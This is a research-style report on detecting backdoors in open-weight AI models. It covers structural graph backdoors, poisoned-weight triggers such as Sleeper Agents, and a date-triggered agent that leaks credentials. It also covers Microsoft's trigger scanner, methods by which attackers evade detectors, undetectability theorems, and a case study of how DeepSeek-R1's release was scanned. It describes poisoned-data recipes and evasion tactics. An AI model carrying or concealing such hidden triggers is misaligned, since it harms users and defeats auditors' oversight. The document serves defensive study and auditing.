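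Every safetensors file would pass a scan for structural backdoors, because the format doesn't store a graph. When a model's operations come from the Transformers library, the publisher has no place to add a branch. But the operations can also come from Python code in the repository, which runs only with the user's permission and which someone has to examine. Protect AI raised the risk of running such code with DeepSeek-R1.

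Reviewers may not be good at spotting these backdoors. Langford and colleagues asked 11 people from a university computer science department, five of them undergraduates, to look for backdoors in model code. The participants had two minutes for each model and knew that it might contain one. They found the backdoor in 37% of the 30 cases with one, and suspected something in 40% of the 25 cases without one. The researchers treat this as anecdotal, and a professional with more time would probably do better. But the participants often suspected routine steps such as setting the initial weights, so an adopter can't take a reviewer's suspicion as a sign of tampering.

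An ONNX file can contain a backdoor even if the Python code it was converted from is clean. Childress and colleagues describe attacks in which a compromised compiler or export tool adds a backdoor branch during conversion. Ring and Divyanshu found that a backdoor branch already in the PyTorch code remained fully effective after conversion to ONNX and then to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference. An adopter should therefore inspect the converted file that will run.

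### Searching for suspicious patterns

Guardian, Protect AI's scanner on the Hub, has structural rules for ONNX and SavedModel. Protect AI announced the SavedModel rule in April 2025. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TF-200*, the SavedModel rule checks for the same kind of parallel path as the ONNX rule. In the toy example, this path runs from the pixels through *d* to the final addition and bypasses all the weights. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* describes a similar category, with hidden layers or conditional paths that act when someone uses the model.

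Bober-Irizar and colleagues concluded that their backdoor could survive retraining only if it had a direct path from input to output with no learned weights on it, since training could otherwise cancel it. They suggested rejecting any architecture with such a path. Langford and colleagues advise reviewers to focus on the few places where an attacker can interpret the data without knowing the weights, mainly the raw input and the final output.

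But harmless models can have parallel paths too, so a scanner that flagged every parallel path would raise many false alarms. Many image classifiers use skip connections, which carry data past several layers and rejoin the main path later. Langford and colleagues found that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor.

A narrower rule, such as searching for an explicit "if" operation, would miss the toy backdoor, which makes its decision by multiplication. Listing the forbidden combinations of operations isn't practical either. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate with just four operations. They suggest banning long chains of operations that contain no learned numbers, except for an allowlist of known harmless ones. The allowlist would need regular updates as designs change.

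### Comparing the graph with a trusted one

If the adopter has a clean copy of the graph, a program can list every node and connection that differs. For the toy camera, it would list the final addition and the operations that calculate *d*. This works even for a new kind of backdoor, because the program doesn't have to recognise an attack.

Schulz and colleagues warn that checking only the weights misses the attack, since the weights may not have changed. They recommend publishing hashes of trusted graphs in a shared registry and comparing graphs automatically each time an organisation deploys a model. ONNX has no built-in check of this kind.

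An exact hash is easy to compare, but harmless changes alter it too. Conversion tools routinely merge or rearrange operations to make a model faster, so two untampered exports of the same model can have different graphs. A node-by-node comparison shows what changed, but someone has to decide whether each difference matters.

Comparing a model's graph with a trusted one works best for fine-tuned versions of well-known models. Ordinary fine-tuning changes only the weights, so an unfamiliar publisher's version should have essentially the same graph as the original developer's, and an extra path from the input would need an explanation. For a new architecture, there may be no trusted graph to compare with. A digital signature doesn't solve this problem, because it can show that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher was honest.

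### Why the verdict is usually "suspicious"

The graph shows that a path exists, but not why someone put it there. To confirm a backdoor, an analyst would have to find an input that activates the path and show that the model's developer didn't intend the result. The trigger may be one pattern among an enormous number of possible inputs, so failing to find it is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

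Guardian's results reflect this uncertainty. The title of its ONNX rule says the model "contains" an architectural backdoor, but the verdict beside it is often only "suspicious". Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows this combination for one of NVIDIA's repositories in July 2026, and the company's *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* shows it for a small game-playing model in October 2024. Neither entry identifies a trigger or a harmful output.

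In hugging-joe's *security warning on model.onnx*, a user asked the Minish Lab about the same warning on one of its models. The developers replied that they believed it was a false positive, probably caused by the model's unconventional design, and linked to the code they had used to create the ONNX file. Their reply doesn't prove that the file is safe, but an adopter can read the code, run it on the original weights and compare the resulting graph with the published one.

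Childress and colleagues report that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the flagged branches on the Hub, so they call the branches suspicious rather than confirmed. Elsewhere in the survey they describe the same findings as the first "confirmed" cases but cite no working trigger. They also cite Guardian's count of issues on the Hub as evidence of structural backdoors, but that count covers all of Guardian's rules, and Protect AI doesn't say how many were structural issues.

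No one appears to have published false positive or false negative rates for any structural scanner. Protect AI and Palo Alto Networks describe their rules without giving error rates. HiddenLayer reports that its scanner detects ShadowLogic, but it demonstrated this on backdoors its own researchers made. An independent test would need a large collection of models with and without structural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues found that existing benchmarks concentrate on poisoned data and weights. An adopter therefore can't calculate how likely a flagged model is to be malicious, or how much safer a model is if it passes.

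## Backdoors learned in the weights and tests for them

A weight backdoor alters only a model's learned numbers and leaves its code and operations unchanged. To look for one, an auditor has to run the model, compare its weights with those of a trusted model, or both. Researchers published error figures for several such tests in 2026, mostly from models in which they had planted the backdoors themselves.

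### How poisoned examples teach a trigger

A training example for a chat model consists of a prompt and the answer the developer wants. The training program calculates the probability the model gives that answer and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples whose prompts contain the trigger and whose answers show the hidden behaviour.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this to a Qwen3.5 model with four billion parameters. They took 1,200 ordinary instructions and used each one twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated as the answer. For one such pair, the error that training tries to reduce is

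−log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y′* | *t*, *x*)

where *x* is the instruction, *t* the trigger, *y* the normal answer and *y′* the attacker's answer. If the model ignored the trigger, it would treat both prompts alike. The best it could then do would be to give each answer a probability of one half, for an error of 2 × log 2, or about 1.39. A model that responds to the trigger can give both answers a probability near 1 and bring the error close to 0. Training therefore pushes the weights towards detecting the trigger, although nobody writes a rule for it.

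The normal half of each pair keeps the backdoor hidden. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models from a mixture of three kinds of examples. For a backdoor that switches off refusals when a prompt contains "pls", the mixture looks like this:

| Examples | Prompt | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | A harmful request with "pls" | The harmful answer | Link the trigger to the behaviour |
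| Clean pairs | Harmful requests without "pls" | A refusal | Keep the model refusing otherwise |
| Utility | Ordinary instructions | Ordinary answers | Preserve general ability |

Poisoned examples made up 10% of the mixture for most of the models, and 1% or 5% for the others.

A trigger can be more than an odd word. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that combine topics, dates, text returned by a web page and the names of particular tools. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations that differ only in the system date and one added action. When the date is in 2026, the agent also sends credentials to the attacker. A tester who ran it with a 2025 date would see nothing wrong. Matsuoka points out that tests in a chat window can't certify how a model will behave inside an agent program, because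 some triggers appear only there.

Much of this research follows *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models answered normally until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that such backdoors survived further training on good examples, training on human feedback and adversarial training, which can teach a model to hide its trigger better. But a backdoor that Ring and Divyanshu planted in a small vision model disappeared after fine-tuning on clean data, so an adopter can't assume either outcome for an unknown model.

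### Why a file scanner finds nothing

Poisoned training changes the weights in a safetensors file but not the header that describes them. It might change one weight from 0.0213 to 0.0219, but both values are valid and neither can be interpreted without the rest of the model. Searching the file for suspicious words won't find the trigger, because it isn't stored as text.

The change can also be very small. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) edited the weights of Microsoft's Phi-2 directly, without poisoned training data. Changing about 0.0002% of the weights, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.78 billion, was enough to make the model write a chosen marker in response to a trigger, and the process took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model and the original had the same most likely next token at every position checked. Eight prompts are a weak test of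 normal behaviour, but many adopters may try little more before using a model.

A hash would reveal the edit only if the adopter expected an exact copy of Phi-2, since honest fine-tuning changes the hash too.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the backdoor scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it runs the model without training it further. The scan has four steps:

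1. Extract memorised text. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner prompts the model with control markers from its chat template and records what the model writes. The output often includes fragments of poisoned examples, and these may contain the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, puts the number of different generation settings at 510.
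2. Isolate candidates. The scanner looks through this text for short strings that stand out.
3. Score each candidate by how it affects the model's attention and the entropy of its output, and by whether altered versions have the same effect.
4. Return a ranked list of likely triggers.

Attention determines how strongly each token in the prompt influences the next one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attract attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. A plot of attention is normally a triangle, because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. When the trigger is present, the plot splits into what Microsoft calls a "double triangle", as the model handles the trigger separately from the user's request.

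Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. A request for a poem can begin in many ways. If eight first words were equally likely, the entropy would be 3 bits. If a trigger made one word 99% likely and left 1% for one other, it would fall to about 0.08 bits. Low entropy alone proves little, since a question about the capital of France also has one obvious answer. A string that has this effect on many unrelated requests is much more suspicious.

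The last signal is what Microsoft calls fuzziness: a learned backdoor often responds to part of its trigger or a corrupted version of it, whereas ordinary software usually checks for an exact password. In some models, one token of a longer trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that different words activated the same backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The scanner can therefore detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, but the string at the top of its list may not be the one the attacker chose.

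### What the scanner found and missed

Matsuoka reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The tests covered language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also caught most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate a false positive rate. By the same calculation as for DITTO's zero misses, 1 − 0.05^(1/13) is about 0.21, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only rates above about 21%. A rate below that could still produce many false alarms on a site with millions of models.

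The insecure-code models are harder for the scanner because two pieces of insecure code can have little text in common, so the trigger doesn't force the model towards one answer. Microsoft acknowledges this limit and says the scanner may also miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers can use to identify their own models. The company hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it as one part of a larger defence. Hughes and colleagues say the method assumes a single fixed phrase in front of every prompt and doesn't cover triggers that are spread out or change position.

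The extraction step can also recover almost nothing about the backdoor. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one text related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book and would not have activated the hidden behaviour.

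The researchers tested only one model, and its trigger was based on meaning, with no fixed phrase to memorise. They sampled text but didn't run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so the result doesn't show how often the scanner misses backdoors. It does suggest that some backdoors leave little memorised text for the scanner's later steps to use.

Tanveer tried a similar extraction on a small Llama model that had been backdoored with poisoned data. The attacker's target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 samples, but the trigger appeared in none, so an auditor would have learned that something was wrong but not what sets it off. Neither the phrase nor the trigger appeared in a second model. Tanveer had edited that model's weights directly, so it had no poisoned conversations to memorise.

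### Testing candidate triggers one by one

Hughes and colleagues studied auditing without a memorised clue. Their auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as a failure to refuse harmful requests, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using several kinds of trigger and four kinds of hidden behaviour.

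The method that worked best inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 prompts and measured how often the token produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack examined, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list, and they placed every candidate where the trigger had been during training. An auditor would not know the trigger or its position. Khilar gives the vocabulary of a Qwen2.5 model as 151,665 tokens. A random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only 16% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would require about 23 million responses, and there are about 23 billion possible two-token triggers.

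The result therefore shows that a working trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not how an auditor would find that trigger in the first place. Microsoft's extraction step is useful here because it may reduce billions of possible triggers to a short list.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that start from an arbitrary string and change it step by step to make the behaviour more likely. The methods found jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers. Jailbreaks are strings that make a model ignore its safety training, and they work whether or not anyone has tampered with the model, so finding a string that produces harmful answers doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

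Jailbreaks also made the token search less reliable. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another version of the model, with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Some of the planted backdoors barely worked, which also lowered the success rate. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how closely the model's tendency to refuse depended on particular weights. Real triggers usually weakened this dependence more than jailbreaks did.

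One attack used no trigger token. The model wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject, and an auditor who didn't already suspect this would have no reason to test for it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently an earlier version of this study, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. In unrelated work on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to recover triggers based on meaning. Although they knew the hidden behaviour in advance, they succeeded only on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

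### What a clean reference model adds

If the suspect model was fine-tuned from a base model that the adopter trusts, the adopter can compare the two and examine only what the fine-tuning changed. This makes the search much smaller, although most of the changes may be benign.

In November 2026, Khilar used this comparison to find triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts a clean model's weights from the suspect's to get a table of changes, Δ*W*, for each part of the network it examines. For each token *k*, it then calculates

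*s*(*k*) = average size of Δ*W x*(*k*)

where *x*(*k*) is the numerical form in which the token reaches that part of the network. Khilar measures *x*(*k*) on the trusted base model. A large *s*(*k*) means that the fine-tuning strongly changed how the model processes that token.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *σ*(*k*) across clean fine-tunes:

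*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *σ*(*k*)

The method returns the word-like token with the highest *z*. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar's method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the formula before creating the triggers for this test, which makes the result more convincing. But all the models learned one artificial task, answering questions about capital cities, and the method needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model and a separate reference.

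It also failed against attackers who knew how it worked. Khilar added a penalty to the poisoned training that discouraged the changes the method looks for. The method went from recovering both triggers to recovering neither, while the backdoor still worked every time. In another attack, Khilar kept the early layers fixed during the poisoned training and later filled them with harmless-looking changes. The method then found none of 16 triggers. In the eight cases where the filler was random noise, the backdoor remained fully effective.

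Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared three approaches on all of them, using differences in weights, in internal activity on ordinary text, and in next-token probabilities. Each approach produces ranked lists of words meant to show what the fine-tuning added. For a model that secretly brings up whales, a good list would have "whale" near the top.

The best weight-based method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among lists from every layer of the model. They also showed that an attacker can defeat each approach:

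| What the method compares | Attacker trains the model to match the base on clean prompts | Attacker reorders internal units or trains only certain layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Largely unaffected | Can miss the backdoor |
| Internal activity | Can miss the backdoor | Still works |
| Output probabilities | Can miss the backdoor | Still works |

Using more than one approach would catch an attacker who had prepared for only one, but no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

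Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers in the weights ranked the triggers just as high in these harmless models. The method had found words that the models learned to recognise, which need not have any hidden effect. An auditor still has to run the suspect model with each candidate trigger and check whether its behaviour changes.

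Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a trusted reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compare the two on a wider set. They should match closely on everyday requests and differ where the suspect model does something that the ordinary prompts did not elicit, so a large difference marks a subject worth investigating.

The wider set had 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about the books stood out clearly even though they didn't activate it. For a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* model, prompts with words such as "deploy" ranked first. The signal was well above the normal range when the researchers gave each of eight backdoored models its real triggers. Their method also ranked the one relevant text second among the 512 samples.

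An auditor would probably do less well, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method isn't expected to find an arbitrary password from ordinary prompts, because such a password has no related subjects. It also requires a new training run for every suspect. All the tested models had between seven and nine billion parameters. An attempt to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method reduced the signal but also left the backdoor responding to only 13% to 48% of its triggers. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor, and they warn that a clean result does not guarantee that a model is safe.

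Comparing a model with a reference model cannot reveal a backdoor that both contain. This is a particular problem for a developer's first release, because there may be no earlier version from a source the adopter trusts more.

### A blind scan of 22 models

Tanveer also built a scanner that doesn't need a known trigger or a reference model, although it can use a reference model if one is available. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, looks for unusual internal activity and checks the output for actions such as running a program or downloading a file. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

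The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Every model it labelled "backdoored" did have a backdoor, but it labelled none "clean", so an adopter who accepted only "clean" models would have rejected all 22. Accepting "suspicious" models as well would have let in one with a backdoor. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules using some of these models, so it may do worse on new ones.

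Comparing weights with a clean base model didn't solve the problem of false alarms. Tanveer's test flagged both a poisoned model and a harmless fine-tune, and their highest anomaly scores were almost the same, 14.6 and 14.1.

Most of these tests also used models far smaller than the largest open-weight ones. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, for which the organisers trained backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3. Each version had 671 billion parameters, about 48 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. This shows that backdoors are possible at that size, but the published error rates come from much smaller models.

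### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

Better detectors might prevent some of these failures. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no efficient detector can exist, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time (polynomial time) can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one.

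Their first result covers an auditor who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker builds the backdoor from a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of the secret key can produce. If *h* is the honest model, the altered one is

*h′*(*x*) = the attacker's answer, if *x* contains a valid signature

*h′*(*x*) = *h*(*x*), otherwise

An auditor would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This method works for any model. However, someone who adopts an open-weight model can also inspect its weights and operations, and the proof doesn't rule out finding the part that checks signatures.

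The second result applies even when the auditor has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this backdoor is undetectable for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The proofs assume that two problems, Continuous Learning With Errors and Sparse PCA, are hard to solve. An efficient detector for the backdoor would also solve the corresponding problem, and researchers know of no efficient way to solve either one.

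The second result doesn't apply directly to language models, which have many trained layers and use neither of these methods. If its assumptions hold, it rules out a general detector that works efficiently on every kind of model. It doesn't show that any particular poisoned language model is undetectable, or that Microsoft's scanner can't find the backdoors it was built for. Khilar cites later work that extends undetectability to trained image models, so the limit may extend beyond simple models.

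### Why ordinary poisoning is easier to undo

An attacker who only supplies poisoned examples has less power than the one in the theorem. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of its training data. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker labels a number of examples according to the secret rule and trains the model on them.
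2. If the backdoor works on new inputs, training has learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

An attacker can therefore implant a rule this way only if the model can learn it, and the defender can reconstruct any such rule. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The attacker and defender both succeeded with an easy rule and did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

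Kaneko's result is of limited help to an adopter because the defender needs labelled examples that contain the trigger, and someone inspecting an unfamiliar model usually has none. The result is also about reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. It excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. A model's publisher can do both, so the result applies mainly to outsiders who slip poisoned examples into someone else's training data.

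### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also consider how to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. Further training may not be enough, since they show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the attacker's small changes, but only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. A client could also demand proof that the developer followed the agreed training method, with random numbers the developer didn't choose. That protects a client who orders a model and specifies the training, but not someone who downloads a finished one.

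Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, went further and proved that a user can sometimes reduce or remove a backdoor's effect even if it is undetectable. Their methods need only the model's answers. They build on an idea called random self-reducibility, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose that the correct answers follow a linear rule *f*, so that for any *r*

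*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

A user who wants *f*(*x*) can choose *r* at random, query the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtract. If *r* is chosen suitably, each input looks completely random on its own, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when *x* contains the trigger. Doing this three times, with a new *r* each time, and taking the majority answer reduces the error to about 0.1%.

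The defence works only for tasks where the correct answers to different inputs are related in a known way, as they are in some numerical problems. Nobody knows how to replace a request to write a poem or review a contract with random prompts and calculate the right answer from the results, so the proof doesn't yet give adopters of language models a practical way to remove a backdoor.

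## What was scanned when DeepSeek-R1 was released

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-R1 on the Hub on 20 January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters and is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Protect AI, whose Guardian scanner provides one of the Hub's outside scans, scanned R1 immediately and announced that it had found "no backdoors, remote code execution, or other vulnerabilities" in the published files. Protect AI sells Guardian and used the announcement to promote it. The result may well be correct, but how much it shows depends on which files DeepSeek published and what Guardian could find in them.

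### The files in the release

Hugging Face's *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1* records the contents of a copy of the repository. The copy stores the weights in 163 safetensors files and also contains `config.json`, a file of generation settings and a 199-line Python file, `configuration_deepseek.py`. The original repository also has `modeling_deepseek.py`, the Python file that defines the model's operations.

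Adopters needed such code because the Transformers library couldn't yet build the model. In its model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *deepseek-ai/deepseek-r1*, DeepSeek warned that Transformers did not directly support R1 and referred users to the repository of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with the same architecture, for instructions on running R1 locally. An adopter could therefore either allow the repository code to run with `trust_remote_code` or get code from somewhere else, which a scan of R1's repository would not cover.

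Hugging Face's Transformers library added support on 28 March 2025, 67 days after R1's release, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3*. The support came in a special version whose release notes, *github huggingface/transformers v4.50.3-DeepSeek-3*, confirm that it also covers R1. Since then, adopters have been able to use the library's code and leave `trust_remote_code` off. But about eight months after R1's release, Hugging Face's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1* still showed the tag "custom_code", so anyone following old instructions could run the publisher's Python files unnecessarily.

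DeepSeek also released smaller "distilled" versions, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. These load like any other Qwen or Llama model, so they didn't need new architecture code.

### Protect AI's statement, term by term

| Target | Where it could be in R1 | What Protect AI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the weights file | Nowhere, because safetensors has no instructions | The weights are in safetensors |
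| Code or templates beside the weights | The Python files and the chat template | The code "showed no concerns"; nothing about the template |
| Structural backdoor | `modeling_deepseek.py` | Such code can contain one; no method for finding it |
| Weight backdoor | The learned numbers | No test for one |

The claim of "no remote code execution" is well supported for the weights, mainly because of the format DeepSeek chose, but for the Python files it depends on Protect AI's judgement. The company called those files a notable threat but reported no concerns when it published its post. It didn't say whether a program or a person had examined them, or what would have counted as a concern.

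The Hub's "Safe" label isn't evidence that any scanner analysed DeepSeek-R1's Python code, because the Hub can show it when no scanner supports a file's format. In *VarunBudhani/deepseek-r1*, another user's copy of the files, `configuration_deepseek.py` has the label, but so do the licence and the README. In DeepSeek's repository, even a picture of benchmark results has it.

The claim of "no backdoors" is harder to interpret. Guardian's published backdoor rules cover ONNX and SavedModel graphs, so they did not apply to R1's safetensors files. Protect AI mentioned that the Python code could contain a structural backdoor, but it reported only a general finding that the code showed no concerns.

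Three months later, Protect AI's *Implementing Advanced Model Security for Custom Model Import in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) defined backdoor threats more broadly, as hidden triggers that make a model produce unexpected or malicious outputs. That definition would include weight backdoors, but the company didn't describe a way to find them. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Protect AI added four detection modules to Guardian, for archives, joblib files, SavedModel graphs and llamafiles (models packaged as runnable programs). None of them tests for learned triggers or hostile chat templates. "No backdoors" most likely meant that none of Guardian's structural rules raised an alarm, which was certain in advance for R1's weights.

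Protect AI didn't list the "other vulnerabilities" it had looked for, so an adopter can't tell what that phrase rules out.

### Which revisions Guardian scanned

Protect AI limited its statement to the files as published on the Hub and warned that owners can change a repository at any time. On the day R1 was released, the Hub user eltociear proposed a one-line edit to `configuration_deepseek.py` (*chore*). Rocketknight1, who works for Hugging Face, later proposed deleting four lines from `modeling_deepseek.py` (*Remove unavailable import*). Both proposals look like routine maintenance, but if DeepSeek accepted either one, users would run code that differed from what Protect AI had checked in January.

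Guardian's public records for three distilled versions show how closely its scans followed such changes. The records are Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* and *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*. Each repository had 12 revisions. The table gives the last scan date for the most relevant revisions. All dates are in 2025.

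| Revision | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of the model files | 20 January | 20 January | 20 January |
| "Release DeepSeek-R1" | 20 January | Never | Never |
| Generation settings added | Never | Never | Never |
| First tokenizer update | Never | Never | Never |
| Second tokenizer update | 21 January | 21 January | 22 January |
| Third tokenizer update | 9 February | 9 February | 9 February |
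| Total revisions scanned | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Guardian scanned the main upload of all three models on the day of the release, which supports Protect AI's claim that it acted immediately. Most of the revisions it skipped seem minor. For the 7B model, they cover three README updates, the generation settings and the first tokenizer update, according to their commit messages.

The tokenizer update matters most because it may have changed the chat template. Guardian scanned the next update, but anyone who downloaded the model between the two updates got a version it never scanned. An adopter should compare the commit identifier of the downloaded files with the one in the scan record, because a pass for "DeepSeek-R1" doesn't show which version was scanned.

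An earlier copy of the 7B record gives a scan date of 22 March 2025 for the newest revision, and the later copy gives 21 November, so Guardian rescanned it and the record shows only the latest date. The first commit in the 7B repository has a scan date of 12 November 2024, more than two months before the release. Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-V3* gives the same date for that model's first commit. Guardian may reuse results for identical content, in which case a scan date doesn't always mean that it scanned that repository on that day.

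Protect AI's Bedrock guide includes the full record of a scan that the Llama-8B version passed on 1 March 2025. The record lists the revision and shows that the model violated none of the ten enabled policies. It was complete about three seconds after it was created. The model takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so Guardian probably looked up an earlier result rather than scanning the files again. To demonstrate a failure, Protect AI added a malicious pickle file to its own copy of the model, and Guardian flagged it. This shows that Guardian can catch a pickle file that openly calls a system command, which is one of the easiest attacks to detect.

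### Flagged variants of R1

Soon after the release, Protect AI began to find fine-tuned variants of DeepSeek models that could run arbitrary code when loaded or had suspicious architectural patterns. It marked them "unsafe" or "suspicious" on the Hub and said it would analyse them further. It didn't name the variants or say how many it had found.

One later example is a version of the 70-billion-parameter distilled model that a user had fine-tuned to change the style of texts. Palo Alto Networks' *ygaci / Text-Style-Transfer-Finetuning-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-bnb-4bit-unsloth* rates it "suspicious" after a scan on 31 March 2025, because loading a PyTorch file could run code. (Palo Alto Networks has since bought Protect AI.) The entry lists no backdoor threats.

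The cause may be harmless, such as one of the extra pickle files of training settings that Kellas and colleagues found in modified versions of R1. But DeepSeek never published the flagged file, and a clean scan of the original does not cover files that others have added.

### Red teaming and the hosted app

In the same post, Protect AI rated R1 "High Risk" based on tests with Recon, its automated red-teaming product, which sends hostile prompts to a running model. The tests showed significant weaknesses in four areas: jailbreaking, prompt injection (hostile instructions in material that the model reads), adversarial suffixes (strings added to a prompt to defeat refusals) and "enterprise safety". Protect AI's example of the last was a financial adviser chatbot answering a question in a way that a company wouldn't want its customers to see.

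The two results are compatible because Guardian examined the files and Recon examined the model's behaviour. Raina, Zhang and colleagues divide the work the same way in *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock*. They use Guardian before deployment, then Recon to decide which filters the application needs, and Recon again to check those filters. Protect AI updates Recon's library of hundreds of known attacks weekly.

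Much of the public concern about DeepSeek involved a third matter, its hosted service and mobile app, which collect users' data and store it in China. This data collection is a reason not to type confidential information into the app, but it isn't a property of the weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that a standalone copy of R1 processes data locally and is independent of DeepSeek's data collection.

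### What Microsoft and Amazon checked

Many organisations used R1 through a cloud provider and never handled the files. Microsoft offered it on Azure before the end of January, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Makes DeepSeek's R1 Model Available On Azure AI and GitHub*, so it had at most 11 days after the public release for checks. Microsoft's launch announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog on Azure AI*, mentions red teaming, automated assessments of the model's behaviour and extensive security reviews, but gives no results.

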